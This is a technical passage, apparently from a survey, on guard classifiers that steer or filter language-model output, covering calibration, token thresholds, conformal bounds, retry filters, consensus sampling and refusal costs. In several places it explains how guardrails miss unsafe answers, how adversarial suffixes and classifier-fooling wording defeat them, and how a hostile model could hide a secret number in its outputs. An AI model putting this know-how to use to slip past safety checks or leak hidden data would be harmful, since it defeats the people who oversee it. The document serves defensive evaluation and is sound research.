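On prompts that used tricks to get past a model's safety training, WildGuard's verdicts were usually right, but its probabilities were badly off. Its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 92.8%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the answers. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala, so developers need to check calibration on answers from their own model.

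Temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration all adjust a classifier's scores without retraining it. Contextual calibration measures the classifier's bias on a blank input and divides it out, while batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled texts. All three methods preserve the order of the scores, so they can't improve on a threshold that the developer has already tuned, but they do change the results of multiplying the language model's probabilities by the scores.

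Contextual calibration worked best on prompts for most guards, reducing Llama-Guard2's expected calibration error (ECE) from 22.9% to 20.0%, but it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Temperature scaling worked better on answers. It reduced the ECE of a Mistral classifier from the HarmBench project from 17.8% to 14.6%, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. These gains are small, perhaps because each temperature was fitted on one small dataset and applied to all the others.

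Temperature scaling did much better when the fitting and test data came from the same pool. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) split about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks evenly between fitting and testing. Fitting a single temperature per model cut the ECE of six general-purpose language models to between a third and a sixth of its original value, without changing any verdict. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.375 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.625, so the soft product would give U a probability of 84.4%. Using that model's raw scores would suppress U about ten times as strongly as the evidence warranted.

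A temperature pulls every score towards 0.5, so it can't remove a bias towards one label. That would also require adding a constant to the logits. Llama-3.1-8B had this bias in Hu's test, where it wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. The four dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

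Newer guards aren't necessarily better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards, including its own LLaDA-Guard, and the table shows five of them. Ranking quality is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect.

| Guard | Ranking quality | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
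| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best of these five classifiers but has the worst ECE. Llama Guard 4's log loss is more alarming because it is above 0.69, which a classifier would get by scoring every text at 0.5. Llama Guard 4 must therefore sometimes give wrong scores that are very close to 0 or 1. In a soft product, one such score can reduce a good token's probability to almost zero. Llama Guard 4's ECE is only slightly worse than WildGuard's, so this problem can't be seen from ECE alone.

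LLaDA-Guard hides some of a text's words and measures how well it can restore them, first given the label "safe" and then given the label "unsafe". The difference between the two log-probabilities is the classifier's logit. Every hidden word contributes to this number, which may explain the better calibration. By default, LLaDA-Guard repeats this with three random sets of hidden words, so it scores the text six times. Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the guards a tenth at a time. The conventional guards' risk estimates often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually.

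Guards can also give too much weight to the prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues replaced answers with a single space and found that Llama-Guard3 gave the blank answer an average safety score of 0.63 after safe prompts and 0.16 after unsafe ones. This is a mistake if the task is to judge the answer. It could be right as a prefix score, but only if the generator usually complies with such prompts. If the generator usually refuses them, a threshold of 0.5 would reject every opening, including the refusals, while the soft product would hardly change.

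*ProbGuard* measured calibration on prefixes, using the first 5 to 20 tokens of answers to harmful prompts. For each prefix, the target was the share of 16 sampled continuations that a judge model marked as unsafe. For answers from Qwen3-8B on one dataset, Qwen3Guard's streaming version had an ECE of 0.098, against 0.025 for a model trained on such targets. The comparison favors the trained model, because Qwen3Guard was trained to classify text rather than to predict how it would end. Still, it shows how much a developer can reduce calibration error by training on the quantity that the soft product needs.

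The trained model takes as input both the sampled tokens and the generator's probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Scoring each candidate would therefore require an extra pass of the generator, as it would with a probe.

Even a carefully tuned threshold may not carry over to new data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts can produce a very different false-alarm rate on real users' messages. *UniGuard* (2026) adds a calibration term to the guard's training loss, which made a confidence threshold tuned on development data work better on unfamiliar kinds of input.

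### How value-filtered decoding works

Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding, their token threshold method, to limit false interventions. Their program accepts the first drawn token whose prefix score is at least the threshold c. If no token passes, it picks the highest-scoring one. In the main experiments, it drew one token, then drew 39 more only if the first failed.

The scores come from a small three-layer network that reads the generator's hidden states. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled answers each. Because unsafe answers were rare, the training loss gave them a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. With an ordinary cross-entropy loss, that weighting alone would lower a true score of 0.90 to 0.79. The network ranked answers well but was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13 to 0.20. Poor calibration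 combined with good ranking is much less of a problem for a threshold than for a soft product.

If the scores were exact, filtering could only raise the chance of a safe ending. Whenever the text's own score is at least c, the scores of its possible next tokens also average at least c, and removing the lowest ones raises that average. Einbinder and colleagues use this to show that the filtered text's chance of ending safely is at least c at every point. For the same reason, such a text always has at least one next token that passes, but the program still needs the fallback when none of its 40 draws passes. Exact scores would protect more than this bound implies, because a finished unsafe answer would score 0 and any threshold above zero would reject it.

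### The bound on false interventions

A false intervention occurs when the generator was writing an answer that would have ended safely, but its score dipped below c on the way. For one prompt that the generator answers safely with probability p, Einbinder and colleagues prove that

P(score ever falls below c | answer is safe) ≤ [c ÷ (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

The proof tracks the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers to the prompt, divided by its probability among safe ones. This ratio starts at 1, and its average across safe answers stays at 1 as the text grows. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that behaves this way has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the score falls below c only when the ratio exceeds 9 × 9 = 81, so the filter interferes with at most one in 81 safe answers, or about 1.2%.

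Raising c to 0.5 loosens the limit to 11.1%. The limit is also 11.1% if c stays at 0.1 but only half of the answers to a prompt are safe. If only a tenth are safe, the limit is 100%, which makes it useless. An output filter with a perfect judge makes no false interventions, because it judges each answer only after it is complete.

The proof holds only for exact scores. For estimated scores, Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control, which sets the threshold from held-out examples. The developer chooses a target rate α for interfering with safe answers, has the unmodified generator answer new prompts, keeps the safe answers and records the lowest score each one reaches. With 860 safe answers and α = 0.05, the developer uses the highest threshold that would interfere with no more than 42 of them. The chance of interfering with a new safe answer is then at most 5%, averaged over the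 random choice of held-out answers.

This guarantee holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, but it limits only the harm to safe answers. A classifier that produced random numbers would satisfy it, yet would interfere with unsafe answers no more often than with safe ones. The guarantee also requires the held-out and new answers to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. *Conf-Guard* (2026) applies a conformal guarantee to attacks that unfold over several messages. It tuned its system on 10 attack strategies and tested it on three others, where the guarantee often held but occasionally failed.

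### What the filter achieved in tests

Einbinder and colleagues found that the actual rate of false interventions stayed close to α. The table shows the results for different targets on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which the requests are often harmful. The unmodified generator's answers were safe 84% of the time.

| Target α | Answers left unchanged | Judged safe | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
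| 0.05 | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.45 | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.65 | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.85 | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At the strictest target, the filter changed about a sixth of the answers without making them measurably safer. Safety improved only when the target allowed the filter to disturb a quarter or more of the safe answers. On BeaverTails, another set of harmful questions, safety improved only at a target of 0.45. This classifier is therefore far from achieving the 1.2% in the earlier calculation. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because the judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful.

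Interventions can also make a safe answer unsafe. In one published example, the generator was turning its answer to a question about firebombs towards history when the filter rejected a word. The replacement text began to describe how the device is made.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS and two tilt-based methods over a range of settings, using 500 prompts for each. At a given level of safety, the filter's answers were the most similar to the generator's own, largely because it left many answers unchanged while the other methods changed every one. It balanced safety and helpfulness at least as well as the other methods on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. On a third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, it had no advantage in helpfulness.

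The fallback to the highest-scoring token mattered less than the lopsided example of U and S suggests. With 40 draws, the fallback rate was below 10% everywhere except on HH-RLHF at α = 0.85, where it was 68%. Varying the number of draws from 10 to 80 did not visibly affect safety.

All the safety figures are weakened by the use of the same Llama-3.1-8B model to label the classifier's training data and judge the results. If the model mislabels a harmless phrase as unsafe, the classifier learns to penalize it, and the system then gets a better safety rating for avoiding it. Einbinder and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by hand and agreed with it on 256 of 280 cases (91.4%), much better than Hu's results for the same model with different instructions. The shared judge probably distorts the absolute safety rates more than the comparisons between methods, since every method used the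 same scores.

### Whether a threshold tolerates errors better

Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a threshold withstands errors in the scores better than a tilt does. They measure the damage at one token by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. If no score is wrong by more than η, the distance for a tilt is at most

tanh(λη ÷ 2)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With errors of up to 0.1, this limit is 10% for λ = 2 and 46% for λ = 10.

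With a threshold c, the effect of classifier errors depends on how much probability belongs to tokens whose scores are close to c. If no token's true score is within η of c, errors of that size change nothing. Suppose instead that the acceptable tokens have a total probability of 0.50, including 0.10 from tokens just above the threshold, and that tokens just below it have 0.05. In the worst case, errors exclude the tokens just above the threshold, a change of 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 20%. If all the acceptable tokens are just above the threshold, the change can reach 100%.

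The same proof covers the soft product, which is a tilt by the logarithm of the score. If every score is right to within a factor of k, the distance is at most (k − 1) ÷ (k + 1), which is a third when k is 2. The soft product is therefore much more sensitive to errors in scores near zero than a tilt by the score itself, because a small error there can change the score by a large factor. When the scores are correct, the soft product and a tilt with λ = 4.7 both give U a share of about 8.3%. If the classifier instead scores U at 0.20, its share rises to 18% with the tilt and 64.5% with the soft product.

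A further theorem compares the true safety of the tokens each method picks when errors push every score towards the cutoff c. The threshold picks safer tokens if its chance of picking one whose true score is below c, plus the tilt's chance of picking one whose true score is above c, is less than one. But the comparison favors the threshold from the start, because every token it accepts must score at least c, while the tilt's tokens only have to average c.

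In one simulation, 50 equally likely tokens had scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and c was 0.65. With no errors, the threshold's average true score would be about 0.18 higher than the tilt's. The gap was 0.17 with errors of 0.05 and 0.11 with errors of 0.20.

Einbinder and colleagues then added random noise to the learned scores while generating real answers. They tested five noise levels, including zero, on three datasets, and the threshold produced more safe answers than the tilt in 14 of the 15 settings. On HH-RLHF without noise, 93.5% of the threshold's answers were safe, compared with 90.5% of the tilt's. The standard errors were about two points, so chance could explain many of the individual gaps, but not the 14-point gap on PKU-SafeRLHF without noise.

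The settings were also uneven. An attempt to match the two methods' implied constraints gave the tilt a λ of 0.2, the weakest value in the experiments, and the threshold an α between 0.45 and 0.85. The test shows that a strict threshold still works when the scores are noisy, but it doesn't show that a threshold does better than a tilt that improves safety by the same amount when the scores have no noise.

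### Evidence from image generation

Image diffusion models offer a more direct test of whether calibration improves guidance. These models start from random noise and remove a little at each step. A classifier can guide them towards a chosen subject, such as a dog, by shifting each step in the direction that raises the logarithm of the classifier's probability for "dog". This is the continuous counterpart of multiplying a language model's probabilities by a classifier's score.

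In *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared three classifier set-ups with the same image model. They measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. As the average ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.35 to 0.28, FID improved from 8.27 to 7.17 to 6.94. They then replaced a sharp-cornered function inside one classifier with a smoother one, which cut its ECE from 0.34 to 0.07 and its FID from 7.17 to 6.61. The smoother function also gives the classifier more regular gradients, so better calibration may not account for all of the improvement.

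Classifier overconfidence is a particular problem early in image diffusion. Once a classifier is almost certain that a half-finished image shows a dog, small changes to the image hardly affect its score, so the guidance disappears. In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) briefly retrained a classifier with a penalty for miscalibration and improved FID by about 3%. Similarly, if a text classifier scored every candidate at 0.99 or more, the soft product would barely change the generator's probabilities. But these experiments measure image quality, not safety, so they support calibrating text classifiers only by analogy.

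### A tuning procedure

A developer can set up the classifier in this order:

1. Collect prefixes from the guided system on a realistic mix of prompts, including ordinary ones. Have the unmodified generator complete each prefix several times, and have a judge label the finished answers. Split the prompts into sets for fitting, tuning and testing.
2. Check the ranking before the probabilities. If the classifier can't tell safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt apart, retrain it, because no order-preserving repair will help.
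3. Draw separate reliability curves for early and late prefixes and for harmful and ordinary prompts. Compare log loss as well as ECE, and look closely at scores near zero if the system will multiply by them.
4. Fit a temperature and a constant shift of the logits on the fitting set. Keep them only if they reduce log loss on the tuning set.
5. For a soft product, start with an exponent of 1. Put a small floor under the scores, such as 0.001, so that one confident mistake can't eliminate a good token. Try other exponents only after calibration, and choose between them by the safety and quality of finished answers.
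6. For a token threshold, choose the acceptable rate of false interventions and set the cutoff from the lowest scores of safe held-out answers. Then measure how many unsafe answers it prevents. If the number is too small, a better classifier is preferable to a higher rate.
7. For an output filter, calculate the cutoff from the relative costs of the two errors, and check it on finished answers.
8. Run the chosen system on the test set with a different judge, and have people check a sample of the verdicts. Repeat the calibration whenever the generator, the classifier or the mix of prompts changes.

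## What safety guarantee can be stated

A developer who has calibrated a classifier and chosen a rule may want to promise something about the result. "Guaranteed safe" can mean at least three things:

- The system never releases an answer that the classifier rejects.
- The system releases a truly unsafe answer no more than a stated share of the time.
- That share stays within the limit even when a hostile user chooses the prompts.

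A hard veto on finished answers guarantees only that the system never outputs an answer the classifier rejected. The veto multiplies a rejected answer's probability by zero, so the guarantee holds for any classifier, even one that approves everything. It no longer holds if something overrides the veto, as Einbinder and colleagues' fallback to the highest-scoring token does.

Stating a limit on truly unsafe answers also requires measuring how often the classifier misses them. Einbinder and colleagues avoid this in their proof of a safety floor only by assuming that the classifier's scores are exact. For the limit to hold against a hostile user, it must use the miss rate for the worst prompt anyone can find, which a benchmark average doesn't provide.

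### A veto and a retrying filter give the same answers

Let G(y) be the generator's probability for a finished answer y, and let A(y) be 1 if the classifier accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. The chance that a single draft passes is

a = the sum of G(y) × A(y) over all answers

A filter returns y on its first draft with probability G(y) × A(y). It returns y on its second draft with probability (1 − a) × G(y) × A(y), because the first draft has to fail, and so on. Adding up all the drafts gives

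G(y) × A(y) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = G(y) × A(y) ÷ a

The hard global product multiplies G(y) by A(y) and divides by a, the sum of these products over all answers. It therefore gives the same distribution as the filter, as long as at least one answer can pass. The same holds for the soft global product if the filter accepts each draft with probability equal to its score.

With the same classifier, the veto is no safer than the filter. It releases the same share of unsafe answers and makes the same mistakes. Its only possible advantage is using less computation, since the filter generates 1/a drafts on average and a good decoder can avoid most of them. A veto that works token by token usually samples from the local product instead, which can make it much less safe than the filter.

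### How many unsafe answers get through

Suppose a share u of the generator's answers to a prompt are unsafe. The classifier misses a share m of the unsafe answers and wrongly rejects a share f of the safe ones. A draft is unsafe and passes with probability u × m, and it is safe and passes with probability (1 − u) × (1 − f). After unlimited retries, the unsafe share of released answers is

u × m ÷ [u × m + (1 − u) × (1 − f)]

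The formula is easier to read as odds. Retrying multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by m ÷ (1 − f) for every prompt. With m = 5% and f = 2%, it divides the odds by about 20, which is more than enough if they start at 1 to 99 but far too little if they start at 9 to 1. The table compares retrying with generating one draft and refusing if it fails the filter.

| Unsafe share of drafts | Unsafe after retrying | Unsafe with one draft | Refused with one draft |
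|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 0.56% | 0.50% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 48.5% |
| 90% | 31.5% | 4.5% | 85.7% |
| 99% | 83.5% | 4.95% | 94.1% |

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average in it can be badly misleading. Suppose 99% of prompts never lead to an unsafe draft and 1% always do. Overall, 1% of drafts are unsafe, and putting that average into the formula gives a rate of 0.05% after retrying. But on the bad prompts, the filter keeps drawing drafts until the classifier wrongly accepts one, so they all end in an unsafe answer. The filter therefore adds delay without lowering the actual rate, which stays at 1%.

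Real classifiers can also have much higher error rates than 5% and 2%. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) compared Llama-Guard-3-8B's verdicts with human labels on 7,040 answers to unsafe requests. The guard caught 1,236 unsafe answers and missed 903, and it accepted 4,049 safe answers and rejected 852, so u is 30.4%, m is 42.2% and f is 17.4%. If a filter drew from this whole pool and retried until the guard accepted an answer, 18.2% of the answers it released would be unsafe. With only one draft, it would release an unsafe answer 12.8% of the time and refuse 29.7% of the time.

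### Refusal supplies the limit

A filter that refuses after one failed draft releases an unsafe answer with probability u × m, where u is the probability that the generator's draft is unsafe and m is the probability that the filter passes an unsafe draft. This can't exceed m, however unsafe the generator is. A filter that retries until a draft passes has no such limit, because the unsafe share of the answers it releases approaches 100% as u does.

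The difference comes from rescaling. When 90% of drafts are unsafe, the drafts that pass have a total probability of 14.3%. Retrying and dividing by the normaliser both scale this up to 100%, which multiplies the probability of a missed unsafe answer by seven, from 4.5% to 31.5%. Refusing leaves the 14.3% unchanged and assigns the rest to a fixed message, so missed unsafe answers stay at 4.5%. A veto could have the same limit if the program multiplied without dividing and refused with the leftover probability. The absolute limit therefore comes from refusing rather than from multiplying.

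Allowing only one draft produces fewer safe answers. At u = 90%, it produces a safe answer 9.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for unlimited retries. On an ordinary prompt with u = 1%, the filter refuses 2.9% of the time, and two thirds of those refusals discard a safe draft. A developer can compromise by allowing R drafts, which limits the risk to R × m.

| Drafts allowed | Refused, u = 1% | Refused, u = 90% | Safe answer, u = 90% | Unsafe answer, u = 90% |
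|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 85.7% | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 73.4% | 18.2% | 8.4% |
| 5 | Almost 0% | 46.2% | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 21.4% | 53.9% | 24.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 68.5% | 31.5% |

A second draft seems worthwhile here. It removes nearly all the refusals on ordinary prompts and raises the worst-case risk from 5% to just under 10%. Further drafts add risk on bad prompts and barely reduce refusals on ordinary ones.

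This limit gives some protection against a hostile user, because it still holds if the user pushes u to 100%. But a user who finds wording that fools the classifier raises m, which raises the limit.

### A proof of "almost sure" safety

Several groups have published formal guarantees for systems of this kind. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present a search method called InferenceGuard in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability one".

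One method treats writing an answer as a constrained Markov decision process, a series of choices whose total cost must stay within a budget. Each choice is a token, and a cost model assigns a cost to harmful text. The method tracks the remaining budget and makes the cost of the whole task infinite once the budget runs out. If an over-budget answer had any chance of appearing, the expected task cost would be infinite, so a way of choosing tokens with a finite expected task cost never produces one.

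The theorem assumes that it is possible to stay within the budget and that the program has found the best way to do so. More importantly, "safe" here means "within the budget according to the cost model", so the theorem gives the same guarantee as a hard veto. It doesn't limit harmful answers to which the cost model fails to assign a cost. The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, so that harmless text can't offset a harmful passage. In the experiments, many of the average costs were negative, so the cost model may have allowed such offsetting.

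The program can only approximate the theory. It generates 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats. If none of them passes, it tries once more with different tokens, then continues with the best it has. It can therefore return an answer that is over budget. On Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, the share of answers within budget rose from 29.5% to 91.0%, so 9% still exceeded a limit that the theory treats as certain. On Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, the share rose from 75.9% to 100%. The same cost model was used to guide the search and to grade the results.

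Replacing the last step with a refusal would make the budget guarantee true, but the system would then refuse about 9% of the time on Alpaca. The experiment is better evidence about running time. Picking the best of 500 finished answers under the same budget took 145 seconds per prompt on Alpaca and stayed within budget only 65.7% of the time, presumably because none of the 500 passed for many prompts. InferenceGuard took 71 seconds. Both are much slower than the unguided model, which took 1.1 seconds, but steering partway through found acceptable answers that retrying didn't. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) to future work.

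### A cap on average risk

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's system, also called Safety Game, limits the risk on each prompt separately. It models the exchange as a game against a user whose intentions are unknown. The system chooses among a fixed set of candidate answers and a standard refusal, each with a helpfulness score and a risk score. Both scores are logarithms of probabilities. By default, they come from asking the generator yes-or-no questions about each candidate. Let M be a candidate's helpfulness minus the refusal's, and let Δ be its risk minus the refusal's. A standard optimisation method, linear programming, finds the selection probabilities π that maximise

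the sum of π × M, while keeping the sum of π × Δ at or below a cap T

The system then draws an answer with these probabilities, or refuses if no set of probabilities meets the cap.

A cap on average log-risk can still allow a high chance of an unsafe answer. Suppose the estimated chance of being unsafe is 0.1% for the refusal, 0.01% for a bland answer and 50% for a detailed one. The extra risks are then −2.3 for the bland answer and 6.2 for the detailed one. With T = 0, the system may give the detailed answer 27% of the time and the bland one otherwise, so the chance of an unsafe answer is 13.5%. This satisfies the cap because the bland answer's negative extra risk offsets the detailed answer's positive one.

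Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if no risk score is off by more than ε, lowering the cap T by 2ε keeps the true average within the original cap. The factor is 2 because the candidate's score and the refusal's can both be wrong. The proof is sound, but ε is hard to keep small on a logarithmic scale. If a guard scores a plainly unsafe answer at 0.001, its log-score is off by 6.9. A cap of 0 would then have to drop to −13.8, stricter than any setting they tested.

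Safety Game's main experiment used 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made answers that people had labelled. With Llama-Guard-3-8B's scores, Safety Game selected a safe answer for 419 requests. The paper reports that the best simple threshold selected safe answers for 338, but its results table lists 392, so the advantage could be 81 requests or only 27. Weighted by the selection probabilities, 15.5% of Safety Game's answers were unsafe, compared with 10.9% for that threshold. The paper's claim that Safety Game beats thresholds at every cutoff therefore holds for the number of safe selections but not for the unsafe rate.

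The results depended heavily on the scores. When Llama-2-7B scored the candidates itself, Safety Game's unsafe rate was 5.1%, compared with 27.2% for the best competing method. With Llama-3.2-1B, its unsafe rate was 41.5%, higher than for any of the six alternatives. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to poor calibration in the smaller model. The result doesn't disprove their theorem, because the theorem's assumption about the size of the errors presumably no longer holds, but users still wouldn't get the safety it guarantees.

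### Certifying the guardrail's own score

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses statistics from a calibration set to certify a system that checks text as it is generated. A guardrail model scores the answer so far at the end of each claim, usually a sentence. If the score is bad, the system deletes that claim and writes another. If it can't produce an acceptable claim, it adds random noise to the generator's stored computations to vary the text.

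The certificate starts from the average risk of the system's answers to a set of calibration prompts. Two standard inequalities give an upper limit on the true average at a chosen confidence level. For example, if 1,000 calibration answers had an average risk of 2%, the limit would be just over 3% at 95% confidence. The inequalities in the proof apply only to the average, although the theorem is worded as if it limited the risk of each new answer. An average risk of 2% could mean that one answer in fifty is certain to cause harm and the rest are harmless.

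The "risk" is also the guardrail's own score, so the certificate doesn't cover harm that the guardrail misses. ShieldGemma supplied the scores in the main test, and a ShieldGemma model missed half of the harmful items in Hu's comparison. In principle this is easy to fix, because the same inequalities work with human labels instead of scores. If people checked 1,000 released answers and found none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe answers for prompts from the same source would be at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 checked answers.

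Kang and colleagues also state that their procedure, without the random disturbances, samples exactly from the hard global product, but this appears to be wrong. The program rewrites only the latest claim and keeps any opening that has passed, so it has the same bias as local masking. The proof doesn't account for this bias because it corrects for rejected claims with a single constant for the whole answer, although the chance of passing depends on the earlier claims.

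Kang and colleagues tested their method on two sets of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters optimised to break down a model's refusals. The method had the lowest average risk score of the six they compared, and the certified limits stayed above the observed averages. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored computations, while choosing the best of ten finished answers took more than 40 seconds.

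Testing against these attacks doesn't establish a limit that holds against a hostile user. Kang and colleagues optimised the suffixes against the generator alone, without the guardrail. The certificate also covers only prompts that resemble the calibration set, and an attacker can choose others. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new attack strategies may break the certificate.

### Limiting risk through agreement

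In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) don't use a safety classifier. They assume that a developer has k models and that at least s of them are safe, but the developer doesn't know which. They focus on harm that can't be detected by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture.

Picking a model at random and using its answer is equivalent to sampling from a mixture of the models. If one of three models is bad, it produces a third of the answers. Multiplying the models' probabilities and rescaling can be even worse, as the table shows. In the table, answers A and B are safe, U is unsafe, and model 3 is hostile.

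| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mixture | Rescaled product | Consensus, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 39.9% | 59.9% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 20% |
| U | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 33.4% | 100% | 0.1% |
| No answer | | | | | | 60% |

The hostile model gives every safe answer a probability of zero. Multiplying by the classifier's scores leaves those probabilities at zero, so rescaling gives U all the probability.

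Consensus sampling draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes its probability under all k models. It accepts the answer with probability

average of the s smallest probabilities ÷ average of all k probabilities

If the program rejects the answer, it draws again, and after R rejections it abstains. Here s is 2. The program draws U from the mixture 33.4% of the time, but the two smallest probabilities for U are both 0.1%, so it accepts only about one in 334 of those draws.

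The guarantee follows from what happens in a single round. The chance of drawing an answer is the average of all k probabilities, and multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest. That can't be larger than the average over the s safe models, because no choice of s models gives a smaller average than the s smallest. A hostile model therefore can't raise an answer's chances above what the safe models would give it. Adding up the unsafe answers over R rounds gives

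chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

In the example, five rounds give a limit of 0.5%. The actual chance of U is 0.23%, and the program abstains 7.7% of the time.

A hostile model can still cause abstentions by giving low probabilities to good answers. Let Z be the chance of accepting an answer in one round, which is 0.40 in the example. The program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. If it never abstained, the limit would weaken from R times the safe models' risk to 1/Z times that risk. The factor 1/Z is 2.5 in the example, but it would be 500 if Z were 0.002, and a risk of 0.1% could then become 50%. The retrying filter has the same weakness for the same reason.

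Z depends on how much the safe models' distributions overlap, and for long texts the overlap can be tiny. If two models overlapped by 90% at each token, their overlap on a 100-token answer could be as low as 0.003%. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and expect the method to work better for short or tightly constrained outputs than for free-form writing. The program also needs each model's probability for the complete answer.

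Kalai and colleagues call their image experiment a sanity check. It avoided the problem of overlap because both safe sources were the same model. A hostile third source hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures, so picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few prompts, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 12%. The hostile source was also easy to catch because it put all its probability on a single picture.

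This guarantee comes closest, of those discussed here, to holding against a hostile user. It applies to every prompt and every definition of "unsafe" at once, but the limit is a multiple of the safe models' own risk on that prompt. An attacker would have to plant a hidden trigger in more than k − s models, which may be difficult. Jailbreaks that work on many models at once raise the risk of all of them, and Kalai and colleagues say that the method would need safer models to help against these. Leaks also add up over repeated requests. Each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, or 2 bits with three rounds, so leaking a 67-bit number would take at least 34 answers.

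### What happens without abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. If all R rounds fail, the program keeps the few rejected drafts that came closest to acceptance. From these, it returns the draft whose n − s largest probabilities have the highest sum, where n is the number of models. In the three-model example, that is the draft with the highest probability under any model. A hostile model can easily get its own answer chosen from these drafts by giving it a probability of 100%. With five rounds, this version raises the chance of U from 0.23% to about 2.3%.

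The proof of safety adds a term to the original limit:

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × risk of the fallback

It treats the added term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is the original method's abstention rate, which in the experiments was 72% under ordinary conditions and 83% when the unsafe models colluded. At those rates, the limit depends mostly on the fallback, whose risk the proof doesn't bound.

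The experiments, which simulated the unsafe models, count an answer as safe if a safe model wrote it. By this measure the safe rate rose from 20.4% to 82.9%, largely because the new version answers where the original abstained. If these rates are shares of all cases, the remainder shows the cost:

| Conditions | Method | From safe models | From unsafe models | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
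| Ordinary | Always answers | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Colluding | Always answers | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new version is far more useful, but it delivers about twice as many answers from unsafe models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a compromise in which a coin flip after R failures decides whether to abstain or use the fallback. This halves the added term, but the term is still too large to ignore at these abstention rates.

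## Measuring the cost in fluency, helpfulness and refusals

A system that gave every prompt the same polite refusal would satisfy almost any safety guarantee. Developers therefore also have to measure how often steering causes broken sentences, unhelpful answers and refusals of harmless requests. A bad system can score well on any of the standard measures of these problems.

### What to measure, and how each measure misleads

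Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency. Another language model, often a larger one, computes the probability of each token in the answer. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 25 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 25 equally likely tokens. Dull, repetitive text is easy to predict, so it gets a low, and therefore good, score.

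An average can also hide a few broken answers. In the bachelor's thesis *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, Coroi (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a toxicity classifier. At the steering strength Coroi chose, average perplexity rose only from 2.05 to 2.24. At more than 1.5 times that strength, some answers had perplexities above 110 even when the average stayed low.

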